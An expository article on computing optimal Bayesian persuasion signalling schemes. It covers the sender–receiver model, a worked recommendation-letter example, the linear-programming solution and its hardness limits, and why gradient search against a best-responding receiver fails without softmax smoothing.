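# Computing Optimal Signalling Schemes with Machine Learning and Reinforcement Learning

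## The persuasion problem: a sender, a receiver and a signalling scheme

Bayesian persuasion is a game-theoretic model of how one party, the *sender*, can influence the decision of another, the *receiver*, purely by controlling what the receiver learns. The sender has the information and fixes in advance a rule for revealing it. The receiver knows the rule and that the sender chose it out of self-interest, and then does whatever is best for itself.

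Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the model its name and standard form in *Bayesian Persuasion*, and showed that a sender can often gain even when the receiver is fully rational. Their examples include a school that chooses how coarse its grades will be, and medical researchers who must register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. Persuasion is the central case of information design, the wider study of how information shapes play in games. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) treats persuasion and older work on communication in games as one subject.

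When the problem is small and every number in it is known, a linear program computes the sender's best signalling scheme exactly. Learning methods are worth considering when the problem is too large for a linear program, or when the sender has only samples or doesn't know part of the problem.

### The model

The *state* $\theta$ is the fact that the sender observes and the receiver does not. Both sides start from the same *prior* $\mu(\theta)$, the probability of each state before any communication. The receiver picks an action $a$ from a finite set, which yields $u(a,\theta)$ to the receiver and $v(a,\theta)$ to the sender. A *signalling scheme* $\varphi$ gives the probability $\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)$ of each signal $\sigma$ in each state. (Terminology varies. Other names are information structure, information policy and signalling policy, and Kamenica and Gentzkow call the whole scheme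 "a signal".)

Events run in a fixed order, which Dughmi (2017), in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, sets out as follows:

1. The sender commits to a scheme $\varphi$.
2. Nature draws the state $\theta$ from the prior.
3. The scheme produces a signal $\sigma$ with probability $\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)$, and the receiver sees it.
4. The receiver acts, and both sides collect their payoffs.

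Step 1 assumes *commitment*, meaning that the sender announces the scheme before seeing the state and then follows it. When choosing the scheme, the sender therefore knows no more than the receiver does.

After seeing $\sigma$, the receiver replaces the prior with a *posterior*, which Bayes' rule determines:

$$\mu_\sigma(\theta)=\frac{\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)\,\mu(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta')\,\mu(\theta')}.$$

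Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a signal has no meaning apart from this posterior. If a professor writes "excellent" about every student, the word does not change the reader's beliefs.

The receiver then plays a *best response*, an action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior:

$$a^*(\mu_\sigma)\in\arg\max_a\sum_\theta\mu_\sigma(\theta)\,u(a,\theta).$$

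Anticipating this, the sender looks for the scheme that maximises

$$J(\varphi)=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\sum_\sigma\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)\,v\big(a^*(\mu_\sigma),\theta\big).$$

The scheme enters this formula twice, because it sets how often each signal occurs and, through the posterior, determines which action the receiver takes. When two actions tie for best for the receiver, we usually assume the receiver takes the one the sender prefers.

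### The recommendation letter

Dughmi illustrates the model with a professor who writes letters for graduating students and an employer who reads them. A student is strong with probability 1/3 and weak with probability 2/3. The employer gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 per hire, whatever the student's quality.

With no information, the employer expects a payoff of $1/3-2/3=-1/3$ from hiring, so it hires nobody and the professor gets 0. Under *full disclosure*, the scheme that always reveals the state, the employer hires exactly the strong students and the professor gets 1/3.

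Now let the professor recommend every strong student, and each weak student with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule a recommended student is strong with probability

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+(2/3)q}=\frac{1}{1+2q}.$$

The employer's expected payoff from hiring a recommended student is at least 0 when this probability is at least 1/2, which requires $q\le 1/2$. In that range the employer follows every recommendation, and the professor's payoff is $1/3+(2/3)q$. If $q$ is larger, the employer hires no one. The professor's best choice is therefore $q=1/2$, which yields 2/3, twice the payoff from honest recommendations.

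| Scheme | Chance that a recommended student is strong | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend everyone ($q=1$, no information) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure ($q=0$) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $q=1/4$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| $q=1/2$ (optimal) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| $q=0.6$ | 5/11 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the employer follows the letters' recommendations, the two payoffs add up to 2/3, so any amount the professor gains from a higher $q$ is lost by the employer. At the optimum, the employer is no better off than if it had read no letters.

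Kamenica and Gentzkow's original example has a prosecutor, a judge and a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same prior in a hiring example, where the professor recommends bad students 42 percent of the time, slightly less than 3/7.

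At $q=1/2$ in the letter example, the employer is indifferent and hires only because, by convention, ties are broken in the professor's favour. To avoid relying on this convention, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set $q=1/2-\varepsilon$. The employer then strictly prefers to follow a recommendation, and the professor's expected payoff falls by only $2\varepsilon/3$.

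Breaking ties in the sender's favour is not always harmless. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) give an example in which a judge can convict with either life imprisonment or the death penalty and regards the two as equally good. The prosecutor prefers life imprisonment to acquittal, and acquittal to the death penalty. With a prior of 0.25, the standard solution gives the prosecutor a payoff of 0.5 if the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour and −0.5 if the judge breaks them the other way, which is worse than revealing nothing. For finite problems, they prove that tie-breaking cannot change the sender's equilibrium payoff if every action that is best at some belief is the only best action at some other belief. Almost all finite problems meet this condition, including the letter example, where hiring is uniquely best for a student who is surely strong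 and rejecting is uniquely best for one who is surely weak. The judge's two sentences fail the condition because they tie at every belief.

### What commitment buys

If the professor could decide what to write after meeting the student, every weak student would get a recommendation too. The employer would expect this, so the letters would carry no information, and the professor's payoff would fall from 2/3 to 0. The professor's payoff therefore depends heavily on commitment, and economists have argued about how realistic that assumption is.

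Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption with examples. American prosecutors must by law hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and a soft-drink maker runs its public taste test in front of customers. Dughmi adds that a software operator can publish the source code of its scheme, and users can check by statistical audit that the operator follows it. Reputation can have a similar effect when the parties interact repeatedly over a long period. Even where commitment fails, the model gives an upper bound on the sender's payoff, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication between the same two parties gives the sender a higher payoff.

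Sometimes the sender can reach that ceiling under a much weaker assumption. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) split the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows how the sender gathered information, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot fake it. They keep only the last. Their sender runs some number of experiments, which the receiver cannot observe, and shows whichever results it likes.

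In the paper's example, a customer adopts a product only if they believe it is good with probability at least 3/4, and the prior is 1/2. The seller can run two experiments on average, with the number following a geometric distribution. The seller repeats one test as often as possible and shows a favourable result if there is one. Because the customer allows for failures the seller may have hidden, a favourable result raises their belief to 3/4, rather than the 5/6 it would imply at face value. The optimal scheme with commitment produces the same belief. The general theorem requires that the sender always has at least one experiment, and that the receiver has some justifiable response that, in every state, is no better for the sender than what the optimal scheme delivers. It also assumes that the sender cannot fake results, so it does not apply to a professor who can write anything.

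### Why recommendations are enough

The sender needs only one signal per action, although nothing so far limits the number of signals. This avoids a seemingly hopeless search over all possible schemes, including every way a professor could grade letters from lukewarm to ecstatic.

Action $a$ is a best response to signal $\sigma$ when, for every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)\,\big[u(a,\theta)-u(a',\theta)\big]\ge 0.$$

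This is the comparison of expected payoffs under the posterior, multiplied by the probability of the signal. We can merge all the signals after which the receiver chooses $a$ into a single signal, "take $a$". The inequality for the merged signal is the sum of the old inequalities, so it still holds. The receiver acts as before in every state, so neither side's payoff changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this resembles the revelation principle of mechanism design, except that there the players' information is fixed and here the sender designs it.

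For instance, suppose the professor calls half of the strong students "outstanding" and the other half "good", and also calls a quarter of the weak ones "good". The employer hires after either word, though it is indifferent after "good", and the professor earns 1/2. Merging the two words into one recommendation gives the scheme with $q=1/4$, which also earns 1/2. After the merged recommendation, the employer strictly prefers to hire, so the professor has room to raise $q$.

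In a *direct scheme*, each signal recommends an action. Replacing $\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)$ with $\varphi(a\mid\theta)$ in the inequality above gives an *obedience constraint*, and a direct scheme that satisfies all such constraints is *persuasive*. In the letter example, the constraint that matters is $1/3-(2/3)q\ge 0$. The obedience constraints and the sender's payoff when the receiver obeys are both linear in the probabilities $\varphi(a\mid\theta)$, so the problem can be written as a linear program.

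### Splitting the prior

We can also describe the optimum without referring to signals. Any scheme produces a distribution over posteriors, which must average to the prior when weighted by how often they occur. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition *Bayes plausibility* and show that it is the only restriction on the distribution. If posteriors $\mu_\sigma$ with weights $\tau_\sigma$ average to the prior $\mu$, the scheme $\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)=\mu_\sigma(\theta)\,\tau_\sigma/\mu(\theta)$ produces them.

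So the sender can choose the split directly. Let $\hat v(p)$ be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds posterior $p$ and best-responds. In the letter example, where $p$ is the probability that the student is strong, $\hat v(p)$ is 0 for $p < 1/2$ and 1 for $p \ge 1/2$. The highest expected payoff that splitting can achieve at each prior is given by the *concave closure* of $\hat v$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $\hat v$. In the example, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at $p=0$ to 1 at $p=1/2$ and then stays at 1. At the prior of 1/3 it equals 2/3, which is the professor's optimal payoff.

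The ends of the straight piece give the posteriors 0 and 1/2, which need weights of 1/3 and 2/3 respectively to average 1/3. Putting these into the formula for $\varphi$ gives the scheme found earlier, which recommends strong students with probability 1 and weak ones with probability $(1/2)(2/3)/(2/3)=1/2$.

The sender should reveal nothing if $\hat v$ is concave and everything if it is convex, as it is when the sender and receiver always have equal payoffs. Partial disclosure can do better than both only when $\hat v$ is neither concave nor convex.

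In the optimal letter scheme, the employer is certain whenever it rejects and indifferent whenever it hires. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, outside knife-edge cases, if the sender gains from persuasion, any posterior under the optimal scheme that gives every state positive probability leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions. The posteriors at which the receiver is indifferent form the *decision boundary*, and the *margin* of a posterior is its distance from the nearest boundary. Optimal schemes therefore tend to have posteriors with zero margin. Setting $q$ to 0.51 instead of 0.50 reduces the professor's payoff to zero. A scheme's *optimality gap* is the optimal sender payoff minus the sender's payoff under that scheme. The gap is 1/3 for full disclosure and 2/3 for the scheme with $q = 0.51$.

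The step in $\hat v$ is sharp because the professor can predict the employer's reaction perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that private information on the receiver's side makes the step less sharp, since the same signal may then lead to different actions. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a harder variant, in which the receiver also gets information from an outside source that the sender can neither see nor control.

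Pictures of $\hat v$ run out at two or three states. Beyond that someone has to compute the optimum.

### Three ideas from machine learning

*Gradient ascent* increases a function's value in small steps. Here a list of adjustable numbers $\eta$ describes the scheme, and $J(\eta)$ is the sender's expected payoff. The gradient $\nabla J(\eta)$ gives the rate at which the payoff rises as each number increases, and the method repeats the update $\eta\leftarrow\eta+\alpha\nabla J(\eta)$ with a small step size $\alpha$. In the letter example, the only adjustable number is $q$. At full disclosure ($q=0$) the slope is 2/3, so a step size of 0.1 moves $q$ to about 0.067.

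A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training changes the weights by gradient steps until the outputs score well on a chosen measure. The network could take a state as input and output the probability of each signal, or it could take a whole persuasion problem, including the prior and payoffs, and output a complete scheme.

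*Reinforcement learning* uses sampled rewards to improve a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, without needing a formula for the rewards. The learner tries actions, records the rewards and shifts probability towards actions that did better than expected. Policy-gradient methods make this shift by estimating a gradient from the samples. A signalling scheme is a policy with the state as the situation and the signal as the action, and Lin and colleagues use the recommendation letter as a test task for such methods. This is difficult because the letter affects the professor's reward only through what the employer does with it, and in their experiments the employer is learning too.

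## The exact solution by linear programming and where it becomes too large

A *linear program* maximises a linear function of several unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. With one receiver, the search for the best direct scheme has exactly this form. The unknowns are the probabilities $\varphi(a\mid\theta)$ of recommending action $a$ in state $\theta$, and the program, in the form that Dughmi and Xu use, is

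$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_\theta\sum_a \mu(\theta)\,\varphi(a\mid\theta)\,v(a,\theta)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\varphi(a\mid\theta)\,\big[u(a,\theta)-u(a',\theta)\big]\ge 0 && \text{for all } a\neq a',\\
& \sum_a \varphi(a\mid\theta)=1 && \text{for all } \theta,\\
& \varphi(a\mid\theta)\ge 0 && \text{for all } a,\theta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the sender's payoff when the receiver obeys, and the second contains the obedience constraints. The last two make $\varphi(\cdot\mid\theta)$ a probability distribution in every state.

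The original objective $J(\varphi)$ is not linear, because the receiver's action jumps when the posterior crosses a decision boundary. In the program, each unknown corresponds to a fixed action, so the payoffs that multiply it are constants and the objective is linear. A scheme that puts a posterior on the wrong side of a boundary violates an obedience constraint, so the program excludes it.

With $|\Theta|$ states and $n$ actions, the linear program has $n|\Theta|$ variables, $n(n-1)$ obedience constraints and $|\Theta|$ equations. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 variables, 90 obedience constraints and 1,000 equations, which is routine for a modern solver. Linear programs can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

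The count also limits how much randomness the sender needs. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where at most $|\Theta|+n(n-1)$ of the probabilities are nonzero. Each state has at least one nonzero probability, so at most $n(n-1)$ states can have more than one and need a random recommendation. In the example, at least 910 of the 1,000 states get a fixed recommendation.

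### The letter example as a linear program

Let $x$ be the probability that the professor recommends a strong student and $y$ the probability for a weak one. The professor maximises $\tfrac13x+\tfrac23y$. Obedience after "hire" requires $\tfrac13x-\tfrac23y\ge0$, or $y\le x/2$. Obedience after "reject" requires $y\le(1+x)/2$, which then holds automatically. With $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, the feasible schemes form a triangle, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner:

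| Corner $(x,y)$ | Scheme | Professor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Recommend nobody (no information) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Full disclosure | 1/3 |
| (1, 1/2) | Optimal scheme | 2/3 |

At the optimum, only weak students get a random recommendation.

### Many actions with independent payoffs

The number of variables in the program grows only linearly with the number of states, but there can be an enormous number of states. Suppose the receiver chooses among $n$ stocks, each of which independently has one of $m$ types. A state is a list of $n$ types, so there are $m^n$ states and $n\,m^n$ variables. Twenty stocks with three types each give about 3.5 billion states and 70 billion variables, even though sixty probabilities fully specify the prior.

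Dughmi and Xu illustrate the setting with two stocks, each equally likely to have a short-term return of 0 (low), $1+\varepsilon$ (moderate) or 2 (high). The investor wants the short-term return, while the adviser cares about the long term and gets 1 if the investor buys a moderate stock and 0 otherwise. Full disclosure yields the adviser 1/3, because the investor buys a high stock whenever there is one. Revealing nothing also yields 1/3. The optimal scheme recommends a moderate stock whenever there is one and otherwise picks at random, which yields $1-(2/3)^2=5/9$. The investor follows the recommendation because the recommended stock has an expected return of $1+5\varepsilon/9$, compared with $1+\varepsilon/9$ for the other.

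When the payoffs are identically distributed, some optimal scheme treats all actions alike, and two lists of $m$ numbers summarise it. The first gives, for each type $j$, the probability that a particular action has type $j$ and the scheme recommends it. The second gives the probability that this action has type $j$ and the scheme recommends a particular other action. For the two stocks, the lists are (1/9, 5/18, 1/9) and (2/9, 1/18, 2/9), in the order low, moderate, high. Obedience then requires only one inequality between the lists.

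The hard part is determining which pairs of lists an actual scheme can produce. Dughmi and Xu do this with auction theory. Recommending one of $n$ actions is like giving a single item to one of $n$ bidders, and economists already know which allocation probabilities an auction can achieve. The resulting algorithm is exact and runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $m$.

They also give a cruder scheme that avoids this question. For the two stocks, the relaxed program has a value of 2/3 for the adviser, which no scheme can achieve because neither stock is moderate with probability 4/9. Its solution can still be used to label each stock separately. A moderate stock is always labelled "high", and any other stock is labelled "high" with probability 1/4. If the investor buys a stock labelled "high" whenever there is one, the adviser's expected payoff is 1/2, not far below 5/9. When payoffs are nonnegative,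 this method always achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63 percent, of the optimum.

If the actions have different distributions, the auction analogy fails. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's optimal payoff is then *#P-hard*, at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof starts from the problem of computing the average absolute value of $\pm a_1\pm a_2\dots\pm a_n$ over all $2^n$ choices of sign. They left open whether an algorithm could draw recommendations from an optimal scheme, one state at a time, without computing the optimal payoff.

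### Many receivers

When $k$ receivers each decide whether to act, a recommendation is the set of receivers whom the sender urges to act. There are $2^k$ such sets, more than a billion for thirty receivers, and the linear program needs a variable for each set in each state. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) studies the case in which each receiver's payoff depends only on the state and its own action. How hard the problem is to solve then depends on whether the sender can signal to each receiver privately or must use *public signalling*, where all receivers see the same signal.

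In one of their examples with $k$ receivers, the state is good with probability $1/(k+1)$, and each receiver gains 1 by acting in the good state and loses 1 by acting in the bad one. The sender gets 1 if anyone acts. With private signals, the sender urges everyone to act in the good state and one randomly chosen receiver to act in the bad state. Each recommendation to act is right half the time, so the receivers obey and the sender always gets 1. With a public signal, the identical receivers all act or all abstain, and the sender's best expected payoff is $2/(k+1)$, which is 0.2 for nine receivers.

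Private signals are also easier to compute. Obedience for a given receiver depends only on how often the scheme recommends acting to that receiver in each state, so $k$ obedience constraints suffice when the sender always prefers more receivers to act. Dughmi and Xu prove that a polynomial-time algorithm exists exactly when one can quickly find the set of receivers that maximises the sender's payoff plus an arbitrary positive or negative weight for each member. This is possible when only the number of acting receivers matters, or when the payoff is *supermodular*, meaning that each extra receiver adds more when more of the others act. For *submodular* payoffs, where each extra receiver adds less when more of the others act, Dughmi and Xu achieve $1-1/e$ of the optimum minus an arbitrarily small amount.

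Under public signalling, obedience must hold for every receiver separately after every signal. The problem becomes *NP-hard*, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Dughmi and Xu show that even guaranteeing some constant fraction of the optimum is NP-hard when the sender simply wants as many receivers as possible to act.

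Their proof turns a graph into a persuasion problem. Each vertex is both a receiver and an equally likely state. A receiver gains 1/2 by acting in its own state, loses 1 in a neighbour's state and loses a little in all others. If two neighbours both act after a public signal, each must consider its own state at least twice as likely as the other's, which is impossible because they share a posterior. The acting receivers therefore never include two neighbours, and approximating the size of the largest set of vertices with no two neighbours is a classic NP-hard problem.

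*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reports that most later work responds by allowing schemes to violate obedience slightly. Under this relaxation, *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) gets arbitrarily close to the optimum for two actions and submodular payoffs.

Organisations in which managers see everything their subordinates see fall between the private and public cases. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely states and three receivers, who act when their belief in the good state reaches 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3 respectively. The sender needs at least two of them to act. With private signals, the sender can achieve this with certainty. The probability falls to 5/6 if the first receiver also sees the other two receivers' signals, and to 3/4 if the second receiver sees the third's signal as well.

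Zabarnyi's algorithms cover hierarchies in which nobody has two direct superiors who are not themselves in one chain of command. They assume two states, whereas the results for private signals allow any number:

| Sender's payoff | Private signals | Hierarchy, two states |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount per acting receiver | Exact, polynomial | Exact, polynomial |
| Depends only on how many act | Exact, polynomial | Exact, polynomial |
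| Supermodular | Exact, polynomial | NP-hard; approximation worsens with depth |
| Submodular | $1-1/e$, minus a small amount | Constant fraction if depth is bounded |

The problem with supermodular payoffs is already hard when the receivers form separate chains of three. If the hierarchy can have any shape, the problem is hard even when the payoff depends only on how many receivers act.

When receivers influence one another's opinions, the guarantees are even weaker. *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games* (2025) gives an algorithm that optimises a signalling scheme for each of the $n$ agents in turn and keeps the best one. This achieves at least $1/n$ of the optimum, and doing substantially better is NP-hard.

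### Receivers of unknown type

The number of signals can also grow exponentially with a single receiver if the sender doesn't know its payoffs. Suppose the receiver has one of $K$ types, with known probabilities. Two signals are now interchangeable only if every type responds to them in the same way, so a direct signal must list one action per type. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses this signal set, which has $n^K$ members when there are $n$ actions. Five actions and ten types give nearly 10 million signals.

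*Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) shows that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the optimum is NP-hard, even when the type probabilities are known. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) proves that this holds even with only two actions.

*Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) avoids the problem by changing the game to one where the sender can ask for the receiver's type. The sender offers a menu with one scheme per type, and the receiver reports a type before the sender observes the state. Extra constraints make a truthful report at least as good for the receiver as a lie. Each scheme then needs only one recommendation per action, and a linear program of polynomial size finds the best menu. With 100 states, five actions and ten types, this program has 5,000 recommendation probabilities,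 compared with almost a billion in the original formulation.

*Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) shows that when there are many receivers of unknown type, even private signalling with supermodular payoffs is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. If the receivers report their types, this case can again be solved in polynomial time.

The computation can also become too large when the receiver has an outside source of information. The running time of the algorithm in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* grows like 2 raised to the product of the number of states and the number of possible outside signals. With ten states and two outside signals, that factor is already about a million. It is still an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists when the receiver has two actions.

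### Fewer signals than actions

If the sender has only $M$ signals for $n$ actions, it must choose which actions to recommend. A school with three grades, for example, cannot recommend ten different jobs. With ten signals and fifty actions, there are about 10 billion possible choices, and a linear program can find the best scheme for any one of them. Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2016), in *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, prove that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard. Limiting the number of signals can also reduce the sender's payoff to a fraction on the order of $M/|\Theta|$ of what unlimited signals would yield.

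Special structure can make the problem tractable here too. In one of their cases, a mediator knows a buyer's valuation and informs a seller who sets the price. If the mediator wants to maximise the seller's revenue, the best scheme divides buyers into $M$ consecutive ranges of valuations, and a simple algorithm finds the ranges exactly. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) handles independent action payoffs by finding a good subset of actions, then using one signal to recommend each.

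### Several senders

So far the linear program has existed but been too large. With several independent senders it disappears. Hossain and colleagues consider senders who all observe the state and signal simultaneously to one receiver. Take two senders and hold the second's scheme $\pi_2$ fixed. The first sender's best reply $\pi_1$ maximises

$$\sum_\theta\sum_{s_1,s_2}\mu(\theta)\,\pi_2(s_2\mid\theta)\,\pi_1(s_1\mid\theta)\sum_a v_1(a,\theta)\,y(a\mid s_1,s_2),$$

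where $y(a\mid s_1,s_2)$ is the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ after the pair of signals. The first sender controls only $s_1$, so it cannot attach an action to the pair in advance. Both $\pi_1$ and $y$ are therefore unknown, and the objective and the obedience constraints contain their product. Such a program is called *bilinear*: it becomes linear if we fix either factor, but not when both vary.

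This program has only 1,100 variables with ten states, ten signals per sender and ten actions, so its size is not the obstacle. One could fix the receiver's response to every pair of signals and solve a linear program for each possible set of responses, but Hossain and colleagues' rough bound on the number of linear pieces is already about $10^{17}$ for two senders with three states, signals and actions.

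They prove that finding a best reply is NP-hard with just two senders, even allowing an additive error of $1/|\Theta|^6$. The proof reduces public signalling to this problem. Each signal from the other sender leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the replying sender is in effect sending one public message to many receivers with different beliefs. The tolerated error is tiny, a millionth for ten states, so the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm with a larger error.

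An equilibrium, in which every sender's scheme is a best reply to the others, can still be easy to find. If the receiver has a unique best action in each state and the senders have enough signals, they can encode that action so that the receiver can identify it without any one sender's signal. No sender can then gain by deviating. With four senders and eight actions, each sender needs only two signals. This equilibrium is ideal for the receiver but often poor for the senders. Hossain and colleagues prove that without unique best actions, and under some tie-breaking rules, finding even one equilibrium is *PPAD-hard*, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. They use neural networks to look for local equilibria instead.

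A single designer faces a similar product of schemes when separate sources each see only part of the state. In an example from *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026), two independent components each contribute 1 or −2 with equal probability, and a buyer adopts if the expected total is at least 0. A designer who sees both components can achieve adoption with probability 3/4. With a separate source for each component, the highest achievable probability is 3/5, which requires one source to provide no information and the other to give a favourable report for every 1 and a fifth of the −2s.

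Jia and colleagues give polynomial-time computable schemes that achieve at least 1/36 of the square of the joint optimum, for any number of independent components and a buyer with a known threshold. The constant is very conservative, since the guarantee in the example is only 1/64, but the square is unavoidable even with two sources.

### Size, missing data and receivers without a formula

These hardness theorems rule out any fast method that succeeds on every instance, including a neural network, so a network trained on many instances can at best do well on similar ones. The size of the linear program is a good reason to use a network when the instances that matter are much easier than the worst case.

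The linear program needs the prior and both payoff functions as coefficients, and the sender may not know them even when there are only two states and two actions. If the sender lacks only the prior and can draw samples from it, Dughmi and Xu solve a slightly relaxed linear program on the sample, without a neural network.

The third difficulty arises when the receiver's behaviour has no convenient formula. Obedience constraints assume that the receiver maximises its expected payoff under the correct posterior. Some departures from this assumption are still tractable. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) studies a receiver with a known, imperfect level of rationality. The optimal scheme depends only on one threshold state and a fraction at that state, and an algorithm finds both in time proportional to the number of states.

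The receiver in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) values each action by the largest of several linear functions of its belief. Merging two signals that lead to the same action can change the action, so direct schemes are no longer enough. The paper's algorithm divides the space of beliefs into cells on which the receiver's choice is constant, then solves a linear program for every combination of $|\Theta|$ cells. This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of states, but with three states the bound is the eighteenth power of the number of linear functions.

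Both methods need an explicit rule for how the receiver chooses. There may be no such rule to put into the constraints when the receiver is a person whose decisions the sender can only observe, or a program that is still learning, like the employer in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

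## Why gradient search fails against a best-responding receiver, and what smoothing changes

Gradient search fails against a best-responding receiver, even in the recommendation letter example. Instead of imposing obedience constraints, it treats the probabilities $\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)$ as free parameters, lets the receiver respond to the resulting scheme, and uses gradient ascent to try to increase the sender's payoff $J(\varphi)$.

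### Pieces, drops and plateaus

Let $a_\sigma$ be the receiver's best response to signal $\sigma$. As long as a change in the scheme is too small to alter any of these actions, the sender's payoff is

$$J(\varphi)=\sum_\sigma\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,\varphi(\sigma\mid\theta)\,v(a_\sigma,\theta),$$

which is linear in $\varphi$. The whole payoff function therefore consists of linear pieces, at most one for each way of assigning actions to signals. With ten signals and ten actions there are up to $10^{10}$ assignments. Where two pieces meet, some posterior lies on a decision boundary and the receiver switches actions, so the sender's payoff usually jumps. Hossain and colleagues prove that this shape, piecewise linear with discontinuities, persists for each sender when there are several and the others hold their schemes fixed.

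In the letter example, where $q$ is the fraction of weak students recommended, the payoff is

$$J(q)=\begin{cases}\tfrac13+\tfrac23q & \text{if } q\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } q>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The optimum is at the edge of the drop. Gradient ascent from full disclosure ($q=0$) with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.067 to $q$ at each step. After seven steps, $q$ is 0.467 and the professor earns 0.644. The eighth step takes $q$ to 0.533, where the employer stops hiring. The payoff and its slope are both 0 there, so the search stays at that point.

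With one parameter, we could fix this by taking smaller steps and keeping the best scheme found. That is not enough with two. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of recommending a strong and a weak student. The payoff then has three pieces:

| Schemes | The employer hires after | Professor's payoff | Share of all schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y\le x/2$ | "recommend" | $(x+2y)/3$ | 1/4 |
| $x/2<y<(1+x)/2$ | neither signal | 0 | 1/2 |
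| $y\ge(1+x)/2$ | "reject" | $(3-x-2y)/3$ | 1/4 |

(In the last row, the two words have swapped meanings.) A gradient search starting at $x=1/2$, $y=0$ moves in the direction (1, 2) and reaches the edge at $x=2/3$, $y=1/3$, where the payoff is 4/9. Any further step in that direction crosses the edge and lowers the payoff. The professor could still get 2/3 by moving along the edge to $x=1$, $y=1/2$, but the gradient contains no information about where the edge runs.

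The table also shows that the problem is non-convex. The schemes (1, 1/2) and (0, 1/2) both earn 2/3, but the scheme halfway between them, (1/2, 1/2), earns 0. A concave function would be at least 2/3 there.

That halfway scheme is uninformative because it recommends strong and weak students equally often. Uninformative schemes are a natural place to start a search, but gradient ascent gets stuck there if the receiver has a single best action $a_0$ under the prior. The receiver then also takes $a_0$ after every signal of any scheme whose posteriors are all close enough to the prior. The sender's payoff is $\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)v(a_0,\theta)$ for all these schemes, so they form a plateau with zero gradient. In the letter example, the plateau covers half of all schemes, so a random start has an even chance of landing on it.

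The linear program avoids drops, plateaus and misleading local optima because its obedience constraints confine it to a single piece, the triangle in the first row of the table. Gradient ascent would also succeed if it projected each step back onto the triangle, but that projection requires the obedience constraints, which the search was meant to avoid using.

### The softmax response

The usual remedy is to replace the best response with a *softmax response*. If $U_\sigma(a)=\sum_\theta\mu_\sigma(\theta)u(a,\theta)$ is the receiver's expected payoff from action $a$ after signal $\sigma$, the softmax receiver takes $a$ with probability

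$$P_\beta(a\mid\sigma)=\frac{e^{\beta U_\sigma(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U_\sigma(a')}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the receiver picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows its behaviour approaches a best response. *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the best response with this smoothed version to train a neural network, because the best response has no usable derivative.

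Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, derive the formula from a receiver that maximises its expected payoff minus $\varepsilon$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its choice probabilities are from a default. When the default is uniform, the solution is the softmax response with $\beta=1/\varepsilon$.

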